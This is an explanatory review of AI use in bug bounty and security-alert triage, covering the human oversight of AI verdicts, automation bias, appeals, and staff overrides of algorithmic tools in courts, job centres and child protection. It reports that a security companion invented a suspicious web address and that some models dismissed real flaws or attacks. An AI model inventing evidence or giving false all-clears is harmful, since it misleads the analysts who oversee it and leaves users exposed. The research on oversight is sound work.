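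Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, from experience at the software company Splunk, that a better general model can't make up for missing product knowledge. Elastic supplied that knowledge as rules, such as which of its products are supposed to fetch outside web addresses. Its system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. If 70% of those reports were bad, rejecting all of them would have matched the human decisions 70% of the time. Elastic also adjusted the rules using its full history of more than 3,300 reports, so some of the test cases may have shaped the system. Early versions accepted the reporter's framing without checking it in over 30% of analyses, yet the system was also too sceptical of reports of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

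HackerOne has tested newer models on 38 cases built from known vulnerabilities and their fixes. Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu, in *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, report accuracy above 80% with a generic set-up and 98% with better instructions and tools. These results are much better than GPT-5's on the public reports, but here the models could also read the code. On a separate set of reports about a web application, GPT-5.5 labelled one real flaw "Fabricated", then "Valid" when HackerOne ran the same input again.

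The results of the same test depend heavily on what counts as correct. One report described a real flaw that let an attacker make a server send requests of the attacker's choosing, but falsely claimed that the flaw also let the attacker run code on the server. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet gave the report partial credit. Opus rejected all of it, which Prins and colleagues count as the better answer. But rejection is worse for users if it leaves the real flaw unfixed. The researcher should be able to drop the false claim and have the rest of the report reviewed.

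Human decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging a model. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. This does not prove favouritism, because accepted reports raise a researcher's reputation. But if reviewers did favour well-known researchers, the test would count a model as wrong for treating both reports alike.

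Public reports aren't a random sample of the queue either. Companies had accepted 86% of the reports in the HackerOne sample, while Elastic's analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up closing.

### False merges and missed duplicates

Duplicate detection can fail in two ways that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. It can miss a duplicate, so staff review the same flaw twice, or it can wrongly merge reports of different flaws, which removes one flaw from the queue and leaves its reporter unheard.

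Wording is a poor guide to whether two reports describe the same flaw. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* explains that reports of the same flaw rarely share language, structure or evidence. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found that AI agents often wrote almost identical findings about vulnerable code and a repaired version of it, with no difference in text, location or type of flaw that would distinguish the two. A system that relies on those clues could close a report of a live flaw as a duplicate of one that engineers have already fixed.

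Many systems first search for possible matches and then compare them. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for bugs, used a search filter that kept 472 of 474 duplicates in a fresh set of pairs. The filter missed very few duplicates at the search stage, but this result does not measure the rate of false merges. Another AI model decided which pairs were duplicates, so the filter could score well even if both were wrong.

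The firmware study does count false merges, and in its basic set-up GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 made none. But zero errors in about 73 reports is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. On average, more than half of the reports that GPT-5.5 flagged as duplicates were not duplicates. GPT-4o did much worse when also given examples from the old bug tracker, wrongly flagging about 24% of the reports that weren't duplicates.

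The study's figures for missed duplicates are much weaker. On average, each model found one of the two known pairs, but Siavash and colleagues had identified those pairs by checking only the reports that at least one model flagged. The count therefore excludes any duplicates that all ten models missed.

False merges also become more likely as a system makes more comparisons. If it compares each new report with five earlier ones, with a 1% chance of a false match each time, it will wrongly merge about one new report in 20. Strict rules can reduce the risk. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tells its models that the same type of flaw in a different location is not a duplicate, which would keep HackerOne's two SQL injections separate. Nitu requires proof that two reports share both a root cause and an affected operation, and the system gives no verdict without it.

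### Attacks that look like nothing

Security alerts come from monitoring software, so no reporter can object when one is wrongly dismissed. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts in five set-ups. Attacks caused 225 of the alerts, so dismissing every alert would have been 82% accurate. The best set-up dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

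The systems often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One of them dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30% when they found some. The two set-ups in which a system reviewed its own verdict corrected 41 errors but turned 211 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Sending an appeal back to the same model in the same conversation could therefore introduce more errors than it corrects.

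A redesigned system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It used a second agent to challenge each verdict the first one proposed. Both agents ran on the same model, but the second couldn't see the first one's reasoning. The system also required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Tsegai and colleagues designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones. Newer models can also do well without this design. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 98 of 100 alerts and 34 of another 35. Its one error in the smaller set was missing one of only five real attacks.

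### Which errors bring a complaint

Appeals can reveal an error only if somebody loses by it, knows about it and has a way to object.

| What the AI system does | Who loses | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Rates a report too high | Researchers whose reports it displaces, and users | Staff, once they read it |
| Rates a report too low | Its researcher, and users | The researcher, if they learn the score |
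| Rejects a real flaw | Its researcher, and users | The researcher |
| Merges two different flaws | The later researcher, and users | The later researcher, if they learn of the merger |
| Misses a duplicate | Staff, who read about the same flaw twice | Staff |
| Dismisses a real attack alert | People whose data is at risk | Usually nobody until the harm occurs |

Overrating is the hardest of the reporting errors to contest. Huntr's 240 reports include 43 Critical and 77 High ones. Suppose staff have time to read 120 reports, enough to cover both groups, and a model rates all of these correctly but also rates 30 Medium reports as High. Staff read the 43 Critical reports and pick 77 of the 107 rated High at random, so about 22 of the truly High reports go unread. The researchers who submitted them may be able to see their own scores, but those scores are correct, and they can't see the reports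 with inflated scores. Appeals would add to the inflation, because researchers almost never ask for lower scores.

Disagreement between models could expose some errors that nobody complains about. In HackerOne's test on known vulnerabilities, majority voting barely helped because the models shared most of their errors, but all three misjudged only one vulnerability. Sending every split verdict to a person would have caught the rest. On the 1,247 alerts, escalating whenever any of the five set-ups flagged an attack would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, while the best single set-up caught 134. Analysts would also have had to read 143 false alarms, and only a separate check of dismissed alerts could have found the 26 attack alerts that all five missed.

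## Experiments with reviewers and with people appealing a decision

Sending a disputed verdict to a person helps only if that person can tell when the AI system is wrong. Experimenters test this by showing people some wrong verdicts and counting how many they accept.

### A false all-clear in a queue of 25 emails

The experiment closest to security triage concerns phishing, fraudulent email that tries to steal passwords or money. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company. Each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and was told nothing about AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons,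 with the emails it flagged as malicious listed first.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added false verdicts. Every queue contained one real attack labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious". To make the false "not malicious" verdict convincing, Bono reused the agent's reasons for clearing a similar harmless email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct answers, verdict shown | Correct answers, control group |
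|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Right | 88% | 82% |
| Attack | Wrong | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 46% | 52% |

In the control group, 17% of analysts (9 of 52) missed the disguised attack, compared with 46% (26 of 56) of those who saw the false verdict. The verdicts also made analysts much better at recognising harmless emails. The other two differences are not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but the sample is too small to rule out that a false one raises the error rate by as much as 25 percentage points.

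Trusting the agent helped analysts on average. Of the 20 emails it called harmless, they classified about 17 correctly with its verdicts and 13 without. The verdicts let them avoid about 14 false alarms for each extra attack they missed. This was a good trade for the analysts because the pay scheme gave them four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. It would be a bad trade for a company that loses more from a successful attack than from 14 false alarms.

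The order of the queue may explain part of the result. Analysts who saw the verdicts had already dealt with the emails at the front, so they may have expected the rest to be harmless. A third group of 59 worked through the same order without knowing about the agent. Comparing this group's errors with those of the other two would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono compares only the other two groups on this point.

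Bono argues that analysts add little by reading emails the agent has cleared, so companies should let the agent close them, as the product already does. Not having to read those emails accounts for 83% of the trial's main gain, a 6.5-fold increase in attacks found per minute. The control group's results support a different remedy, hiding the agent's verdict from analysts. Analysts who didn't know the verdict caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared. They also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, so hiding the verdict makes more sense for appeals or a sample of closed emails than for the whole queue.

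### Do experts do better?

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found similar problems in 2019 when they asked online workers to use a risk score to help predict how defendants would behave before trial and whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants couldn't judge how accurate the score was and didn't adjust their reliance on it to its performance, no matter how the researchers presented it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Green and Chen's work as evidence that human overseers can add errors and biases of their own.

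Expertise seems to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but experts still miss many of them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, compared tutors with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. When an AI system showed them a wrong label, the tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

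Some of the automation bias in older experiments may come from how researchers recruit participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who have a reason to finish tasks as fast as possible. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Bono's trial is an exception. It gave professionals a familiar task and still found a gap of 29 percentage points.

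### Explanations that raise confidence

If reviewers accept wrong verdicts because they don't understand them, better explanations should help. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 24 participants used two designs of explanation to judge whether the flaws that a code scanner had flagged were real. If "unsure" counts as wrong, they were right 46% of the time with one design and 53% with the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

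*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent's work. Participants who read the usual log of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new interface, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This is a problem for people appealing a decision, because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

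The effort needed to check a decision may matter more than the amount of explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A screenshot of an agent trying to open an address without logging in probably meets that condition, but a paragraph on why the address "appears to require a login" doesn't, because the reviewer still has to test the address.

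### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), this improved the joint performance of people and the algorithm when Green and Chen tried it. Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* reports that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also describes an experiment with 373 participants, on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods failed.

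An AI's answer still influences reviewers who have made their own judgment first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI recommendation. Their final estimates gave roughly equal weight to their own estimates and the AI's recommendations. A pathologist whose own estimate was 40% would end up near 50% if the AI recommended 60%. The recommendations influenced estimates whether they made them better or worse, and the influence was stronger under time pressure.

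A company that uses this method should therefore save the first judgement and not let the reviewer replace it. If an analyst thinks a report describes a real flaw and the AI system classifies it as invalid, a second analyst can decide. Asking the first analyst to reconsider would lose much of the benefit.

### Giving reasons for agreement

Reviewers also respond to how much work each answer creates. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly from an AI system. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect, and half also had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

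The extra work made people change fewer figures, both wrong and right, so accuracy barely moved (68% with the extra work and 66% without). A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Wrongly closing a security report is often an error of the second kind, because the reviewer has to know what the company's product is supposed to do to recognise the mistake.

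Triage on HackerOne has a similar imbalance. An analyst has to write up a report to validate it, but agreeing with an agent that the report is worthless takes much less work. Beck's result suggests that this difference in effort discourages analysts from disagreeing with the agent.

A company could correct this by asking for reasons either way. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested the idea on 129 students who had written short research proposals. An AI model suggested eight changes to each proposal, including four that the researchers had designed to be bad, such as one with a fabricated theory and fictitious references. Half of the students accepted or rejected each suggestion without explanation, while the others also wrote a reason each time. Writing reasons cut acceptance of the bad suggestions from 65% to 41% and did not reduce acceptance of the good ones.

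Many of the reasons were superficial, such as "worth adding", and 16% of the students who had to write them still accepted all eight suggestions. Among those who did not accept everything, having to write reasons raised the median time from about two minutes to five. At that rate, a team would review fewer than half as many cases, so requiring reasons suits appeals better than a first reading.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. The audit should help expose superficial reasons, because an analyst who writes "looks right" on every closure will stand out.

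### Planting known errors

Reviewers are worse at finding things that are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked people to pick out cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such cells, students missed 51% of them. If 3% of automatic closures are wrong, the errors are even rarer for the people checking them than the cancerous cells were for the students.

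Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each person has a 49% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, a majority of three people judging independently will spot it about 48.5% of the time. Epping and colleagues observed this effect when majority votes among seven students missed more of the rare cells than individual students did.

They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. Among the known images, the share was 20% for some participants and 50% for others, which raised the overall share for the 50% group to 30%. That group missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms.

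A security team could do the same by mixing closures known to be wrong into the ones its analysts check, but these test cases would take up reading time. If they made up a third of the closures read, a team that could read 115 would have time for only about 77 real ones. Participants in this experiment saw no AI verdict, so the results don't show whether test cases would overcome an analyst's trust in one.

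Warning people about AI errors takes much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments in a medical setting. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced its influence more than giving them the same information as an accuracy rate. Bono told analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that the analysts would have been more careful if told that "one in 20 is wrong".

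### Can an appeal reviewer forget the first verdict?

Someone reviewing an appeal normally knows that the report has already been rejected once. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) tested the effect of similar knowledge in scientific peer review. It asked 133 novice reviewers to assess papers and told some of them that another conference had rejected the paper they were reviewing. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewers who were not told. The study suggests that they may have deferred to the earlier rejection as the judgment of more experienced people.

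*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), by contrast, found no sign that reviewers' first scores held down their revised ones. Participants scored a paper with a weak result, then rescored it after seeing a corrected version with a stronger result. The scores varied more than expected, which made an effect harder to detect. Unlike the novices, who had only a label, these reviewers had new evidence. An appeal with a working demonstration may therefore overcome a reviewer's prejudice more easily than a comment that only says "please check again".

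Hiding the verdict could be worth the extra work. Suppose staff read the 115 appeals in the worked example, 18 of which concern wrong closures, and make errors at the rates in Bono's trial.

| What the reviewer sees | Real flaws reopened, of 18 | Correct closures reopened, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Report with the closing verdict | 10 | 14 |
| Report without it | 15 | 34 |

Staff who don't see the verdict pass about 25 more reports to an engineer for testing. At half an hour each, the extra tests take nearly 13 hours and recover five more real flaws, or about 2.5 hours per flaw. Error rates for phishing emails may not carry over to bug reports, but hiding the verdict would still be worthwhile unless the difference it makes were much smaller.

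A company could hide the AI system's verdict from reviewers by mixing appealed reports with new ones and attaching the researcher's extra evidence. A reviewer may need to know why the report was closed to understand the researcher's reply, so the company can turn that reason into a neutral question, such as "Does this address require a login?" The reviewer then knows what to test but not what the AI system decided.

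### Twenty minutes for 82 answers

Few of these experiments include a backlog. Bono rewarded speed, but the queue had only 25 emails, and nobody had to leave one unread to make time for another. The closest thing to an overloaded queue is a set of workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

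Workshop participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Both approaches use scarce time sensibly, but they put people with unusual cases at a disadvantage. The workshops were meant to improve the design of oversight tools, so they don't show how many wrong grades each approach would miss.

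The experiments are also short. Each of Bono's participants was shown one false all-clear in one sitting, while a real analyst works with the same agent for months and might learn its weak points. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, instead expect "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) raises a statistical problem with experiments that switch an algorithm's advice on and off for the same person. Using the algorithm on one case can change how the person decides the next, even without advice, so the experiment can misjudge the advice's effect.

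### Does an appeal make a decision seem fairer?

Experiments with the people affected by decisions have mostly measured their opinions. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), a large online experiment on content moderation, compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. No form of appeal made participants see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants challenged the decision itself as well as the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency.

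*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes an experiment with a fictional loan application that varied whether people got an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. The experiment had 267 participants, according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Explanations and appeal routes improved participants' views of the information they received and of the procedure, while human oversight had no clear effect. In a later study, human involvement did make decisions seem fairer. Yurrita Semperena argues that this involvement needn't be limited to a person making the final decision.

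The two experiments are less contradictory than they look, because they involved different kinds of dispute. A loan applicant can accept the lender's rules and argue only about how the lender applied them. In many of the moderation appeals, people objected to the rules themselves, which an appeal over one post can't change. Security disputes can be of either kind. A researcher might accept the company's rules and argue that an address doesn't require a login, or might object that the company doesn't pay for that type of flaw.

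*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, but an overloaded team can't easily provide all three. Participants also associated the fairest review with the best chance of a favourable outcome, so their fairness ratings partly reflect hopes of winning.

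### A fair hearing and a corrected error

A review can seem fair and still miss errors. Suppose the shop promises that a person will reread every disputed closure, and that person sees the agent's verdict first. Researchers would probably welcome the promise, since people in Lyons's study wanted human review. But if the reviewer behaves like Bono's analysts, nearly half of the reports of real flaws will stay closed. An automatic test that opens the address without logging in might seem more impersonal but correct more errors.

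These studies of affected people can't settle which is better, because they measured perceptions and preferences, and a fictional loan application has no correct decision against which to check an appeal. A bug bounty platform could randomly assign appeals of wrongly closed reports to different kinds of review, then record how many closures each kind reversed and how fairly the researchers who appealed felt they had been treated. It would also need to include some correct closures, because the harder test of a fair procedure is whether people who rightly lose still accept it.

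*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 56 bug hunters about what mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the answers and interviewed 24. Communication problems, including slow or missing replies and disputes, were the most serious difficulty. Reputation was one of the weakest motives for taking part, so restoring lost points may matter less to many hunters than getting an answer. The research predates the surge in AI-written reports. It also records only the hunters' side of each dispute, and some of the companies they complained about may have been right to close the report.

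## How often staff override AI recommendations in working systems

Unlike most participants in experiments, staff in a working system answer for their decisions and often know things their AI tool doesn't. By overriding the tool, or departing from its recommendation, they can protect people who never learn that there was a decision they could have appealed.

Many field studies count how often staff override a tool's recommendations. Fewer test whether the overrides improved decisions, and hardly any record whether an objection from the affected person prompted the override. Most of the evidence comes from job centres, child protection and courts, where the tools are usually statistical scoring systems, much simpler than the language models that read bug reports.

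### One profile in 170

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers and received a profile. About a third of people got the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

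Counsellors knew they could override the system, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once, but doing so was unattractive. They had to type a justification that the ministry could check, and the software warned them that it registered every change. They also had little time, as 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

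The profiles could have been poor even though staff rarely changed them. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, with unreliable data and a wrongly applied psychometric model. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. If even 5% of the profiles were wrong, staff could have corrected at most an eighth of the errors by changing 0.58% of all profiles.

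The figure also leaves out much of what counsellors did. They had to choose each answer from a fixed list, and the obstacles to finding work on that list didn't include homelessness. Some ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so couldn't correct them.

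American courts also miss some overrides. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Officers in Virginia must justify any departure from the risk tool's recommendation to the court in writing, but they can change the recommendation itself without leaving such a record by interpreting one of the tool's inputs generously. One officer, for example, counted any job of 20 hours a week as employment, whether or not the person paid tax on the income. Similarly, an analyst who thinks a bug report ranks too low could change one of the ratings behind its CVSS score and let the software recalculate the score. A company that counted only direct changes to the final score would not record this as an override.

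### What analysts did with 108 security tickets

Security teams publish almost nothing about how often analysts reverse an AI system's verdicts. An exception is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which studies a university's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks for attacks. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts a report. An analyst then edits the draft or writes a new report, and closes the ticket. Six experienced analysts used the companion on 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

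How often the analysts overrode the companion depends on what counts as an override. They used at least some of its draft text in 91% of tickets, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% and deleted its recommended action in 31%.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
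| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

Local knowledge explains at least 15 of the 36 cases in which analysts departed from the companion's verdict. Of the 26 alerts that the companion marked uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that university students often set up these tunnels on their own devices, but the companion had no way to look this up. In seven other cases, the companion judged an alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the companion. Most of the others were disagreements about how seriously to take a suspicious signal from an address with a clean record.

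The first row is more worrying because the analysts accepted all 38 all-clears, and nearly half of Bono's analysts missed a wrong all-clear. The companion may have been right all 38 times, but nobody independently reworked the tickets to check. Even with no overrides in 38 cases, the true override rate could be as high as about 8%.

The analysts chose which tickets to give the companion, so the rates may not hold for the whole queue. They also read its draft before deciding, which could have influenced them. In at least one case, the companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst caught it by asking where it had come from. Towards the end of the study, another analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The four-month study was too short to tell whether such reliance would make analysts less watchful.

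They also had time to think. The three busiest analysts' median times to close a ticket ranged from about 8 to 21 minutes, including interruptions. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them and investigated 37%. If people did all of that work in an eight-hour day, they had about two minutes per alert. A seller of AI security software commissioned the survey, but even if the true workload were half as large, analysts would have only about four minutes per alert.

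Surveys of companies that use AI for triage report practices and impressions. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 57% of respondents required a person to review every verdict before closure, while 40% had senior analysts check a sample. 30% said the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's conclusion at least 90% of the time, and 44% said they matched 70% to 89% of the time. Prophet sells an AI triage system, and the agreement rates are users' own estimates. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of 87 core studies, calls for benchmarks that represent production conditions.

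No bug bounty platform appears to publish how often its analysts reject an AI agent's assessment or how many automatic closures turn out to be wrong when staff check them. Social networks also don't appear to publish how often moderators override an AI recommendation before anyone appeals.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

Researchers can test whether staff catch a tool's mistakes only if they know when the tool was wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created such cases. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts further trouble, and they need a supervisor's approval to turn away cases in which a child is at the highest risk of being removed from home. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts about families,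 which made some displayed scores wrong.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 10,946 reports. The tool did influence workers. Before its introduction, they investigated 65% of the cases it would have put in the highest-risk group and 61% of all others. Afterwards, the shares were 77% and 49%.

But the workers didn't follow wrong scores blindly. Among otherwise similar reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. The workers had heard the call and could open the family's records, so they could see a troubling history even when the score was low. Fogliato and colleagues see a slight automation bias when the tool wrongly marked a report as needing a supervisor's approval to turn away, though the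 estimate is imprecise. In an earlier paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had found that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores even when overriding them required that approval.

This is the best field evidence that staff can catch a tool's errors, but the fault didn't affect reports at random. When workers investigated a report whose displayed score was too low, the odds that the family would receive services or have an old case reopened were 2.8 times those for a correctly scored report with the same true score. The workers may have chosen well, or the fault may have affected families in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated. If the latter, the workers were responding to an unusually alarming call rather than a suspicious score.

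### Looking at the score last

Child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, almost never changed a decision because of a risk score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, but told them to reach an initial decision first. Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In both, the team had planned to turn the report away, but decided that somebody should look into it after seeing a score of 16 or 20. There was no statistically significant association between scores and decisions across the reports.

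If a score agreed with their decision, the workers took it as confirmation and never questioned it. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as useless. If a score disagreed with them, they explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to old history or a parent's drinking, or that it left out what the new report described. They were right that it left out the new report, because the model used only historical records. Some other guesses were wrong. For example, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use criminal records.

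In laboratory experiments, making people judge before they see the AI's answer sometimes reduces automation bias. In Douglas County, judging first kept workers so independent that the score had little effect on their decisions. The transcripts can't show whether the children would have been better off if the score had had more influence. A team that set aside a very high score wasn't necessarily careless, because even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance that the child would leave home within two years.

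The teams averaged 12 minutes per report. A security team could use the same order for the few disputed reports it rereads, but using it for the whole queue would lose most of the time an AI system saves.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because the decision often prevents anyone from learning the answer. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Similarly, a company that rejects a bug report may never find out whether the report described a real flaw.

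Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way around this for bail decisions. The method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release the kind of people stricter judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe what happens when those people are released. By comparing judges in this way, the researchers estimated how defendants would have behaved if judges had followed the algorithm, and compared that with the results of the judges' own decisions.

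"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

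*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, offers a simple model that helps explain this split. The algorithm predicts from recorded facts, *X*. The judge also learns facts missing from the record, *U*, but reacts to noise, *ε*, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Overriding helps if the judge gains more from *U* than they lose to *ε*. The security analysts' knowledge of student networks is a clear example of *U*, while a confident tone in a bug report could be part of *ε*.

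Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the same method to 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service in 2022. An algorithm estimated how likely each jobseeker was to find work without help, and recommended either a support programme or searching alone. Jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting but couldn't choose their caseworker, so the matching was close to random.

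If help goes to those who need it most, the people left to search alone should be the ones most likely to find a job. If caseworkers had followed every recommendation, about 59% of the people left to search alone would have found work. With the caseworkers' own decisions, the share was 1.3 percentage points lower. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, even though it classified just 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The agency updated the algorithm in 2023 because of its poor performance.

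The caseworkers had some skill at predicting, since their choices were better than random when they recorded that they had let someone search alone because of good job prospects. Rambjer concludes that many departures from the algorithm's recommendations served other aims. For example, the algorithm recommended immigrants for programmes more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more native Swedes. This lowered employment among the natives and did not change it among immigrants. Part of the measured gap could also come from the data, because Rambjer generally counted people as searching alone if they started no programme within three months, so someone whose programme started late would look like an override.

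These two studies weaken the case for unlimited discretion, but they don't show that people should always defer to a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges override the tools often, and there is little evidence on when this helps. The tools are also not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUC scores between 0.64 and 0.73. This means that when one defendant later gets into trouble and another does not, the tools give the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

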